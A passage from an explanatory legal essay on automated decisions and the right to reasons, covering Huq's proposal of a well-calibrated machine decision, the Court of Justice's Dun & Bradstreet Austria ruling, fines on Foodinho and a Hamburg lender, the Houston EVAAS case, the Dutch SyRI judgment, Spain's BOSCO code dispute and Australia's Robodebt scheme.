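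Responsibility is the third reason, and it too worried the French legislators. Someone must answer for a decision, and a program cannot be ashamed, disciplined or voted out. *Pintarich* is a serious problem for the view that this requires a human decider. The majority's insistence on a mental process let the tax office disown a letter it had sent, whereas Kerr's approach would have bound the office by its letter, whatever anybody was thinking. The Council of State likewise attributed the program's results to the ministry, which had to be able to check them. Responsibility seems to call for a rule that organisations answer for whatever their systems issue. A human decider can even make it harder to hold an organisation responsible, if it can blame a doctor who had only a second to look at the claim.

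### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decider in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He finds that none of four possible grounds justifies it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state reason about each individual case, and harm to society at large. Where a machine is technically suited to a decision, he argues, people would usually gain more from a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that they could enforce in court.

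A program is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Of 100 patients given a 70 per cent chance of going home within 17 days, about 70 should do so. If the Minnesota patients had had a right to a well-calibrated program, they would have had a claim to the data and rules that the court withheld, and experts could have compared the predicted stays with how patients fared.

The 90 per cent figure they rely on now cannot replace that test. Potter explains that it counts only refusals that patients appealed, and according to the complaint, about 0.2 per cent of patients did so. If those patients had unusually strong cases, the program could be much better than the figure suggests. It could also be quite bad, since many who did not appeal were old, ill and possibly unaware that they could. Only a calibration test would settle this, and a patient sent home because of a bad estimate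 would surely prefer such a test to a doctor's signature on the same estimate.

None of the claimants in these cases asked for a human decision after receiving a correct and fully explained result from a machine. This partly supports Huq, though people seldom sue over a correct result, and the argument from role reversal holds whatever claimants want. The Lazio judges called for a human decision even if the program were perfect, but the teachers' situation did not require that.

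Huq's alternative works only where later events, such as a patient's recovery, can show that an estimate was wrong. The Italian postings were not predictions, so the teachers needed a program that followed the rules. Australian law lets the tax office waive interest where that is "fair and reasonable". No later event will show whether a waiver was fair, so there is no outcome to calibrate against, but Pintarich could at least argue about it with an officer.

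## The right to reasons and to contest the outcome

Pintarich knew which officer had handled his request and what they had discussed, so he could argue about the result. When software refuses a request, the applicant often learns only that it was refused. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets applicants ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for the first time on how much a company must tell them, in a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month.

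### A good score and a refusal

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer known as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

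In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges held that she could not tell from this how it had arrived at her score. The judgment was final, but the agency sent her nothing more, so CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. According to the administrative court in Vienna (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022), the city refused in January 2020 because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

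CK appealed to that court, which found strong signs that the agency's information was false. The score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The judges appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her, and then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

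### What the Court required

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the language versions of the GDPR. Some versions use a word for useful, others a word for important, and the German and English words can also mean easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information must satisfy all of them. It took a similar approach to "logic", for which the Czech text has "procedure" and the Polish "principles".

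People therefore have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company must give one even if the calculation is complex. The Court called this a "genuine right to an explanation", which largely settles the scholarly dispute over whether the GDPR contains such a right, at least for solely automated decisions.

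The Court asked for less than the Vienna expert had wanted:

| The expert's minimum | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used |
| The mathematical formula | A complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation |
| The value that the agency gave CK for each factor | The Court did not require it, and said that telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough |
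| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | Same answer |
| Scores from the same calculation for six months before and after hers | If these contain other people's data, an authority or court decides what she may see |

In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that the person must understand how the company used the data. A list of data types would therefore not be enough.

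### One refusal explained twice

An invented case can show how the standard works. A 24-year-old woman applies for a phone contract, and the operator's own software gives her 35 points out of 100. The operator refuses anyone below 50. She asks why and receives this letter:

> We assessed your application with a recognised statistical method. It took account of your payment history, your addresses and your age, and gave them equal weight. Your score was too low for a contract. Our method is a trade secret, so we cannot tell you more.

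The letter fails. It names types of data but not the facts that the software used about her, and she cannot tell what lowered her score. The operator could not repair it by enclosing the complete formula, because she would still have to work out what the formula did to her application. A letter that would probably pass looks like this:

> Your score was 35 out of 100, and we refuse contracts below 50. We used four facts about you. You are 24, you have had three addresses in five years, you have paid your phone bills on time for two years, and a collection agency recorded an unpaid bill of €180 against you in March 2023. The unpaid bill counted most. Without it, you would have scored 60 and we would have offered you the contract. With one address instead of three, you would have scored 41. If you were 40, you would have scored 39. Both of these changes together would still have left you below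 50. If any of this is wrong, or you think it should not count against you, please reply and a member of staff will reconsider your application.

This letter discloses little of the method. Suppose the software starts everyone at 60 points, deducts 25 for the bill, 6 for the addresses and 4 for her age, and adds 10 for paying on time. She learns how her own data affected her score, but not how the software would treat a bill of €20, an older bill or a fifth address. A competitor would need many such letters to reconstruct the formula.

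A credit agency that calculates the score may not know that the operator's cut-off is 50. It could tell her that the score would have risen to 60, but only the operator could tell her that she would then have got the contract. Changing one fact at a time can also mislead her when several facts overlap. If three collection agencies had recorded the same debt, removing one entry might change nothing. The Bayreuth order dealt with this by requiring SCHUFA to leave out the whole group of similar entries.

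### How reasons expose errors

Suppose the €180 bill belonged to a previous tenant with the same surname. The first letter gives the applicant no reason to suspect this. The second states the amount and the date, so she can object, have the entry corrected and get the contract. Without the second letter, she could have found the bill by requesting a copy of her data, but she would not have known that it was why she was refused the contract.

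Similarly, the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal alerted the Vienna judges in her case. The Court of Justice held that if the agency had not sent CK the assessment the operator used, she could obtain it through her general right of access to her data. The agency also had to explain why that assessment differed from the score it had given her. An explanation must therefore describe the calculation that actually led to the refusal.

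The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow CK to check that it is true. In *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour*, the Court's adviser, Richard de la Tour (2024), proposed that it be complete enough for her to verify it and to see a consistent causal link between the method and the result. The Court did not include that requirement in its answer and said only that the general right of access covers checks on the accuracy of her own data.

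A dishonest or careless company could therefore send a convincing letter about a calculation it never made. The second letter offers some protection because it contains a prediction the applicant can test. Once the operator has removed the bill, she can apply again, and if her score is not close to 60, the explanation was wrong or the method has changed. The first letter contains no prediction, so she could not test it.

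### Who decides what stays secret

Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet's claim to secrecy, because as a rule it denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because, as in the SCHUFA case, national law may not fix the balance between competing interests in advance. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

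This takes the first decision about secrecy away from the company. According to *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the secrecy of a score's formula and weights outweighed transparency. The court followed *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in its October 2026 rulings on SCHUFA.

Applicants still depend on somebody else's judgement about material they may never see. The judge may not understand that material, which is why the Vienna court needed an expert. The statistics behind a score may also not count as the applicant's personal data. *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (PPC Land, 2026) reports the case of a man who wanted the figures that an agency had used for his age and place of residence. Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruled on 11 June 2026 that using general statistics to score him does not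 make them his personal data.

The ruling concerned only the general right of access. The judges left open whether Article 15(1)(h) requires agencies to disclose such figures as part of an explanation. In the invented case, the applicant learns that her age lowered her score by 4 points, but she may have no way to find out whether 24-year-olds pay their phone bills less reliably.

### The Austrian judgment of 28 May 2025

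Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the new standard three months after the Court of Justice set it. PPC Land (2025) describes the case of a man who asked a credit agency for his data in 2018. He received a three-page answer that November and complained to the data protection authority in December. The authority missed its six-month deadline, so the case went to the court, which suspended it in July 2024 to await the outcome of CK's case.

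The agency had denied making automated decisions and said it had no specific scores for him. Here, too, insistence on an explanation exposed false information when the proceedings revealed that in 2016 and 2018 the agency had sent companies a rating of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, which stood for very good creditworthiness.

By then the agency had partly explained its method to the court, which summarises the explanation in an interim order, *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024). Income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most, and people with good payment records received ratings between 1 and 3. Age and similar data determined where in that range they fell. The agency assumed that young people posed a higher risk and gave them a higher, and so worse, rating. It called any further detail about the weights an essential business secret.

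That account is better than "equal weighting", but it describes how the method treats people in general, without identifying which facts about this man produced 2.02 or what would have changed the number. The court found that the agency had broken Article 15 and gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation and clearer information about why it used his data. The court rejected the agency's secrecy claim because the agency had not identified the secret information or submitted it for review, despite repeated requests.

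Others in his position may not be able to rely on the ruling. The agency had argued that the automated choice of payment methods caused him no serious disadvantage. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has since required a concrete decision that affected the person, and someone with a very good rating would have difficulty identifying one.

### Whether reasons matter when nothing is wrong

The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view of the decision and contest it. A court could instead value reasons purely as a check on accuracy, since they helped people discover false information in these cases. But people also contest decisions on grounds other than mistakes. The applicant might accept that the bill was hers but reply that she was in hospital when it was due.

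Someone who cares only about accuracy can welcome that reply, since the reason for a missed payment probably helps predict the next one. But the applicant might also object to the use of her age, however well it predicts. More accurate predictions would not resolve that objection, and she can raise it only if she knows that her age was a factor in the decision.

The right to an explanation also has no exception for companies that can prove their scores correct. This is only weak evidence that the Court cares about more than errors, because nobody knows in advance which refusals are mistaken, so a court concerned only with errors would also want everyone to receive reasons. The rule on secrets is stronger evidence. If a judge inspected the whole calculation with an expert and found nothing wrong, telling the applicant about it would hardly make the result more accurate. She would still be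 owed part of an explanation, because the Court repeated the GDPR's warning that a conflict with secrecy should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court did not say why, but a concern for accuracy alone does not explain the rule well.

### Fines for missing reasons

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde (2025)) sent a circular about it to the credit agencies' trade association. The best-known fine came from Hamburg, where the city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000, according to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked for reasons. The fine made up more than 60 per cent of the €775,000 in fines that the commissioner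 had imposed that year.

The commissioner fined the company over its customers' rights to information. The applicants had good credit, so the refusals look doubtful. But a lender may have sensible reasons to refuse such people, for example if they already hold several cards. Without an explanation, neither the customers nor an outsider could tell a sensible refusal from a mistake.

The Austrian authority took a different approach that September in a case against the credit agency KSV1870, following complaints from the privacy organisation noyb. A consumer had applied online for an energy contract and been refused because of an automated score. Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that calculating and transmitting the score violated the ban in Article 22. According to *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* by datenschutz notizen, the authority prohibited the agency from scoring the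 complainant for automated decisions without consent. A good explanation would probably have spared the Hamburg company its fine, but it would not have lifted this prohibition.

The law firm Clyde & Co points out in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) that users of such software must also consider the EU's AI Act. Article 86 of that act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, for a decision that seriously affects them. This includes decisions a person made with the system's help. An applicant whose loan officer weighed the score against her payslips has no right to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR, but under the AI Act she could ask the bank what part the score played.

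#### Food delivery riders in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had punished similar failures years earlier. On 10 June 2021 it fined Foodinho, an Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in a case that affected about 19,000 riders. Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" and let those with higher scores book shifts first.

The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked, had no procedure for them to obtain human intervention, state their view or contest a decision, and did nothing to ensure that the results were accurate. It ordered the company to introduce the missing safeguards, prevent customer ratings from causing discrimination, and check the data the system used, including customer ratings, delivery times, messages to customer service and the battery level of a rider's phone. Foodinho had 60 days to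 start correcting the breaches and another 90 to finish the work on its algorithms.

The following month, the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over its treatment of about 8,000 riders. Deliveroo had been unclear about how its software assigned orders and shifts, and had collected far more location data than it needed. The Garante required better information for riders and regular checks that the software's results were correct. It did not order either company to have people allocate the work. A system that riders could understand and challenge, with tested results, would have met its requirements in both cases.

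In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, for unlawfully using the data of more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in 2022 and the company sent a standard message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The excellence score still lacked the safeguards the Garante had demanded in 2021. Among other measures, the Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite its messages about blocked and closed accounts and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identities.

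The message to the dead rider gave a false reason. Any employee who had looked at the account would have noticed the error, and software that compared the closure with the accident report would have detected it. The case therefore supports requiring accurate reasons more clearly than it supports requiring a person to close accounts.

### The Houston teachers

American law gives no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Constitution forbids public employers from taking away a protected job without due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered how this rule applies when an employer rates employees with a secret formula.

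The school district used EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The program compared the pupils' progress with that of others across the state. The district aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had. The teachers' expert, who had seen much more of the code than any teacher could, was unable to reproduce them either.

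Judge Stephen Smith rejected most of the teachers' claims in May 2017. They had argued that the scores measured teaching so badly that using them was irrational, but even a rough measure can pass the lenient constitutional test. He let the due process claim go to trial. Under earlier case law, a public employer must tell teachers the cause of their dismissal in enough detail to let them show any error. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a teacher's score wrong, and the teacher had no way to show it.

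Correcting an error was also difficult. The district had told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". He tied the right to reasons more directly to finding errors than the Court of Justice did, since finding errors is the only purpose for giving reasons stated in the rule he applied.

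Under the European procedure, a judge receives the trade secrets and decides how much of them the applicant may see. Judge Smith instead thought that a court should overturn a policy of deciding on secret grounds and leave the company's secrets alone. That remedy suits the Houston facts better, because even an expert with access to the code had been unable to check the scores. It would be harder to apply to a phone operator, which has no constitutional duty to give its customers due process.

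The two sides settled that October, before the case went to trial. The district paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The district could still go back to using scores if teachers could check them, and the settlement did not require it to have a person rate the teachers instead.

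## SyRI and the demand that a system can be checked

The Houston teachers wanted to check their own scores, while civil rights groups in the Netherlands went to court over a whole system that nobody outside the government could check. Dutch authorities used this system, the System Risk Indication (SyRI), to search for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020, the court struck down the legislation behind it.

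The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), does not support the common description of the case as a victory for the right to a human decision. The claimants argued that SyRI breached Article 22, but the judges declined to decide the point. SyRI also already had a human check, and the court still ruled against the legislation.

### How SyRI selected people

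Dutch authorities had linked their records for years before a statute regulated SyRI in 2014. In one early project they compared water companies' consumption figures with address records to check how benefit recipients in 65 municipalities lived. Under the 2014 rules, public bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax authority could form an alliance and ask the minister for social affairs to run SyRI on their combined data. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. The judges said it was hard to imagine personal data that the list left out.

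A separate agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model assigned points to each indicator, with more points for indicators that were less likely to occur. A total below a cut-off had no consequences, while a higher one produced a "potential hit". The state gave only a few examples of suspicious facts, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles within a short time, or receiving social assistance as a single person while receiving a healthcare allowance as a married one.

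Suppose, with invented figures, that the garages score 4 points, the vehicles 5 and the mismatched allowances 8, and that the cut-off is 10. A man who restores old cars has 9 points and is not flagged. If an office then fails to record his divorce, he has 17 points and becomes a potential hit.

The agency restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a risk report on each selected person to the bodies in the alliance, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it too. The report stayed on a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

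| Stage | Who carried it out | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | The alliance and the minister | A notice in the Government Gazette |
| Linking and scoring | The agency's software | The categories of data the law allowed, but not the data used, the indicators or the cut-off |
| Choosing among the hits | The inspectorate's analysts | Nothing about how they chose |
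| Issuing the risk report | The minister | Whether the register held a report on the person, if he thought to ask |

The authorities had launched only about five projects under the new rules by the time of the judgment, and the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

### What the court decided

Two Dutch writers joined the civil rights groups as individual claimants. The court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show that SyRI had processed any data about them. Few people could have shown that, since officials did not have to inform those whose records they used. The judges therefore reviewed the legislation without seeing a risk report about a real person.

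The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision prohibited by Article 22 and that weeding out false positives was not meaningful human involvement. The state denied this and said that SyRI would in any case fall under the exceptions. The court agreed with the claimants on one condition of the article, finding that a risk report has no legal effect of its own but affects the person's private life to a similarly significant degree, even if no investigation follows. In paragraph 6.60, however, the judges gave no opinion on whether SyRI met the full definition of an automated decision or qualified for an exception. They called this "irrelevant" to their review under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

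Article 8 protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only on a legal basis, for a legitimate aim and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The Hague District Court accepted the aim of fighting fraud, which the state put at €153 million in social security and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare. It rejected the claimants' argument that the state first had to show that SyRI worked. The legislation failed because its safeguards were not enough to justify the intrusion. The court interpreted Article 8 in the light of the GDPR's principles and found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

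The judges could not establish which facts counted as indicators, how the model combined them or how the inspectorate had validated it. They found it hard to see how a person could defend himself against a risk report without this information. They were also concerned that people whom SyRI had never flagged could not know whether officials had used their data on correct grounds. Reasons for a refusal would not help those people, because nobody had refused them anything. This demand for openness therefore goes beyond the explanation that a credit agency owes an applicant.

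The judges also saw a danger that SyRI would make links based on low social status or an immigration background. They found that nobody could tell whether the state had dealt with this risk, though they did not find that SyRI discriminated. At the time, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was exposing this kind of harm in another system.

Publishing the model might not have been enough to save the legislation, because no independent party reviewed the full set of data in advance. Each body in an alliance judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

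The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but left in place the same bodies' general power to exchange data. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models from two projects, because the claimants could seek them in an administrative court. The claimants won largely because the model was secret, but the ruling did not give them access to it. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes the government's proposed new legislation as "arguably more invasive" than the rules the court had rejected.

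### Why the human check did not save SyRI

Staff at the inspectorate examined the hits for false positives and false negatives before the minister reported anyone, so the state would have had an obvious defence if the court had objected to a machine judging people. Paragraph 6.94 deals with that defence briefly. The judges considered the check insufficient because the way the analysts made the final selection was not public, and because nobody told the people concerned how the check worked or what its outcome was.

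There is still a serious argument for the common description. The court called Article 22 a "general ban", found that risk reports had the significant effect the article requires, and counted that effect against the legislation. The state pointed to its analysts, but the judges gave no weight to a review that nobody could inspect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later treated Uber's fraud reviewers similarly. On this reading, SyRI failed a test of meaningful human involvement that the Hague judges applied without naming it.

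The comparison with Uber is weaker than it looks. The Amsterdam court found that software had made the decisions because it lacked evidence about the reviewers. The Hague judges made no such finding, and they did not ask whether the analysts could overrule the software, what training they had or how long they spent on a case. They objected that the analysts' choices were hidden, like the model's. Publishing the method of selection would have partly met this objection, but hiring more analysts and giving them more time would not have. Judged by what would have satisfied the court, the objection was about process.

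The judgment does not approve full automation either. The court left the Article 22 question undecided, so an open and independently reviewed SyRI without analysts might have passed under Article 8 and still failed under Article 22.

Article 8 also covers systems that Article 22 does not. It has no equivalent of Article 22's word "solely", so a court can apply it to software that only advises officials, the case that worried the European Commission in 1992. A government can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a member of staff to the process, but under the Hague judges' approach it must then also show how that person works.

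### Whether SyRI was accurate

The judges could not tell whether SyRI picked out the right people. The state told them that the inspectorate had validated the model, that the indicators had worked in practice and that the software was a "simple decision tree" which did not learn by itself. It gave them no way to test these claims, because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that the authorities were not using self-learning software, but noted that the legislation allowed for it.

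A judge would need to know how often investigators find fraud at the addresses SyRI flags, compared with addresses chosen at random. Suppose they find it at 30 of 200 flagged addresses and at 10 of 200 random addresses in the same districts. SyRI would then be three times as good as chance, although 170 of the 200 flagged households would have done nothing wrong. Whether that is good enough is a matter of judgement, but a court could at least discuss it.

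The state should have been able to produce some of these figures. The legislation required the bodies that received risk reports to tell the minister what came of them, and required the minister to use that feedback to evaluate the model. The random sample would have needed extra work, but the results for flagged addresses should have been on file, at least for completed projects. Their absence from the case is hard to explain by the need for secrecy, because a fraudster could learn nothing about the indicators from a success rate.

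### The French rule that officials must master the algorithm

France's Constitutional Council had dealt with secret and self-changing software two years earlier, in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. The law under review allowed the administration to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Its challengers argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that a self-learning program could revise its own rules, so that the administration would no longer know on what basis it had decided.

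The Council upheld the law. It reasoned that the algorithm may only apply rules and criteria that the responsible authority has defined in advance, so the government does not hand over its power to make rules. Besides the rule against using sensitive data, the Council relied on other safeguards. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. The authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a legally protected secret. Someone who appeals to the administration is entitled to a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone, and a judge can later demand the algorithm's characteristics.

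The Council added that the authority must master the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to her. It concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules may not be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. A housing office could therefore let software rank applicants by weights that officials have set, but the software could adjust those weights after each failed tenancy only if an official examined and approved the new ones.

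This condition partly concerns who decides, but only who decides on the rules. Officials must know and approve the criteria, but nobody needs to look at an individual file until the applicant appeals. Austria's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 1980, when it let officials approve a program in advance. The French ruling adds that approval is not enough if the program can later change in ways the official never approved.

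SyRI would probably have met the demand for mastery, because the inspectorate knew its own indicators and its analysis unit decided whether to adjust the model after feedback. The French ban on secret algorithms might not have stopped SyRI either, because it covers only decisions that rest on the algorithm alone. SyRI's analysts made a selection, and another body had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. An authority can fully understand its system and still keep everyone else from checking it, as in the Hague case.

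### The source code of BOSCO

In Spain, the dispute was about access to the program itself. The state introduced a discount on electricity bills in 2009 for an estimated 5 million households, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026). After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the conditions and required existing recipients to register again by the end of 2018. A program called BOSCO checked whether they qualified.

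The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO compares them with official records that the company cannot see. BOSCO then shows whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company must follow the result and pass it on. The discount is 35 per cent for vulnerable customers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones.

In September 2018 the Spanish foundation Civio asked the government for the BOSCO program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of everything except the code. Two courts upheld that refusal, citing the state's copyright and expert evidence that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and reach databases on income, disability and gender violence. They also accepted the argument that BOSCO was only a tool, reasoning that an administrative body made the decision and an applicant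 could challenge it in the usual way.

The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest court, overturned these rulings on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges agreed that BOSCO was a copyrighted program and not a legal act. But they held that limits on public access must be narrow and proportionate, and that a mere risk to the state's copyright could not justify secrecy. They took the security risks seriously but noted that the authorities can usually foresee such risks and design the software to reduce them. As Civio (2025) put it, neither security nor intellectual property could "absolutely limit" the right to public information.

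The judges rejected the view that BOSCO is merely a tool. Companies only relay its green or red flag, so the program automatically decides who gets the discount, without giving reasons. The Tribunal Supremo noted that Spain's data protection authority had classified BOSCO in 2024 as an automated decision under Article 22. But, like the court in The Hague, it did not base its ruling on that article. The question before it was whether to release the code, and it decided the case under the law on public information. Civio had not asked for officials to replace the program.

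The state's best argument was that nobody needs the code, because the conditions for the discount are in published rules and an applicant who disagrees with the result can prove that she meets them, whatever the program did. This argument is stronger for BOSCO than it would have been for SyRI, because no published rule defines what makes a person a fraud risk, and the man with the garages would not know what to prove.

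But it leaves each applicant to discover a mistake alone, knowing only that she does not qualify. Civio told the court that errors had already come to light. The program had refused the discount to widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

The specification could not rule out further errors, because it describes what the program should do. Suppose the income limit rises with household size, and a programming mistake leaves out children born in the current year. The specification would state the rule correctly, and the test cases might not include a newborn. Someone reading the code could find the mistake and correct it for every family at once. In this case, access to the code would improve accuracy without requiring a person to decide the applications.

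*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law journal article, goes further than the court. It argues that public algorithms should meet the same standards of transparency as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. This is a modest demand for a program like BOSCO, whose conditions are already public. For a fraud system, it would mean publishing the indicators and the cut-off. The Dutch state's fear has some force here, because someone who learns that renting three garages adds to their score might rent two instead.

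The Hague judges wrote that other legal safeguards might have compensated for the lack of insight into the model, but did not say which. This left room for a solution short of publication. One candidate is an independent inspector who examines the indicators and the success rate in confidence, much as data protection authorities and courts now examine credit agencies' trade secrets. A flagged person would still not know their score, but someone with no stake in catching them would have checked how SyRI produced it.

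## Rulings that turn on error

According to Civio, Spain's BOSCO program wrongly refused widows the electricity discount. They objected to the error, since a correct result from the same program would have ended their objection.

Automated decisions go wrong in different ways. In a data error, the program uses false information, such as an unpaid bill that belongs to a previous tenant. In a rule error, the facts are true but the program reaches a conclusion that they do not support or the law does not allow. In a prediction error, the facts are true and the method is sound, but the person does not behave as predicted. Even if a credit score of 88 is well calibrated, a bank that refuses everyone with that score is wrong about most of them. Some people object to being judged by group statistics even when the statistics are accurate, but that is a separate complaint.

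Each kind of error needs its own remedy. An applicant can have a false entry corrected once she knows about it. A faulty rule affects everyone in the same position, so correcting one file leaves the others with the same wrong result. Prediction errors remain even when engineers do everything right, and an organisation can only reduce them or check for them before it acts.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

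The best-documented rule error comes from Robodebt, the public's name for a partly automated system that Australia's federal government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A recipient's entitlement depends on what she earns in each fortnight, which she reports as she goes. The tax office held the total an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her income in each.

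If the averaged income was higher than what she had reported, the system sent her a letter asking her to explain. If she did not reply or could not prove her earnings, she received a bill for the difference, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight in the first half of the tax year. She then gives up the job to study and claims a benefit of $450 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight.

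| | First half (13 fortnights) | Second half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| What Robodebt assumed | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $450 |
| Benefit that the assumed income would allow | Not examined | $300 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $150 a fortnight, $1,950 in all |

With the penalty, she owes $2,145, although she reported all her income correctly and received exactly what the law gave her. All the data are correct, but the calculation wrongly treated her income as the same every fortnight. The error also works only against her. On an income of $500, she could have received $300 a fortnight in the first half of the year too, but the system examined only the fortnights for which she had claimed.

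Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many welfare recipients do not have one. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, explains on the policy site Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

#### A debt of $1.48

Deanna Amato worked for a café company and began full-time study in February 2012. Her employer had reported paying her $24,811 for the year to June, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). The welfare department averaged this to $949.05 a fortnight and used that figure instead of the earnings she had reported. In March 2018 it demanded $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. The alleged overpayment was larger than the $2,882.20 the department had paid her in those months, because it included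 a fortnight for which she had received nothing.

Amato had moved house in 2014, and the department's letters went to her old address. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. After she asked about it, an officer carried out a quality check, removed the extra fortnight and lowered the debt to $2,504.42, but kept the averaged income.

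She sued in June 2019. The department then used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank, and both answered within two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her in two others. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed by her lawyers, put the net underpayment at $485.16.

A compliance officer made this decision with a calculation tool. The officer phoned Amato twice without reaching her, checked her file, entered her annual income into the tool and concluded that she owed the money. But the officers' instructions let them use averaged tax figures, and let them rely on the earnings a recipient had reported only if somebody had verified them. An officer who followed the instructions carefully would reach the same wrong result as software.

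Robodebt began in 2015 with a manual version, which Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists as the first of four programs. In that version, staff raised debts from the tax data if a recipient did not respond, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report. Before Robodebt, officers had treated a mismatch with the tax data as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details.

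Those earlier reviews were more reliable because officers collected evidence about particular fortnights, and a program could have requested the same payslips. Automation did change the scale, and by late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 letters a week.

#### What the government conceded

On 27 November 2019, the government agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. Justice Davies's orders stated that "no probative material" supported the assumption of even earnings, as The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. It had already repaid the money and now added $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019).

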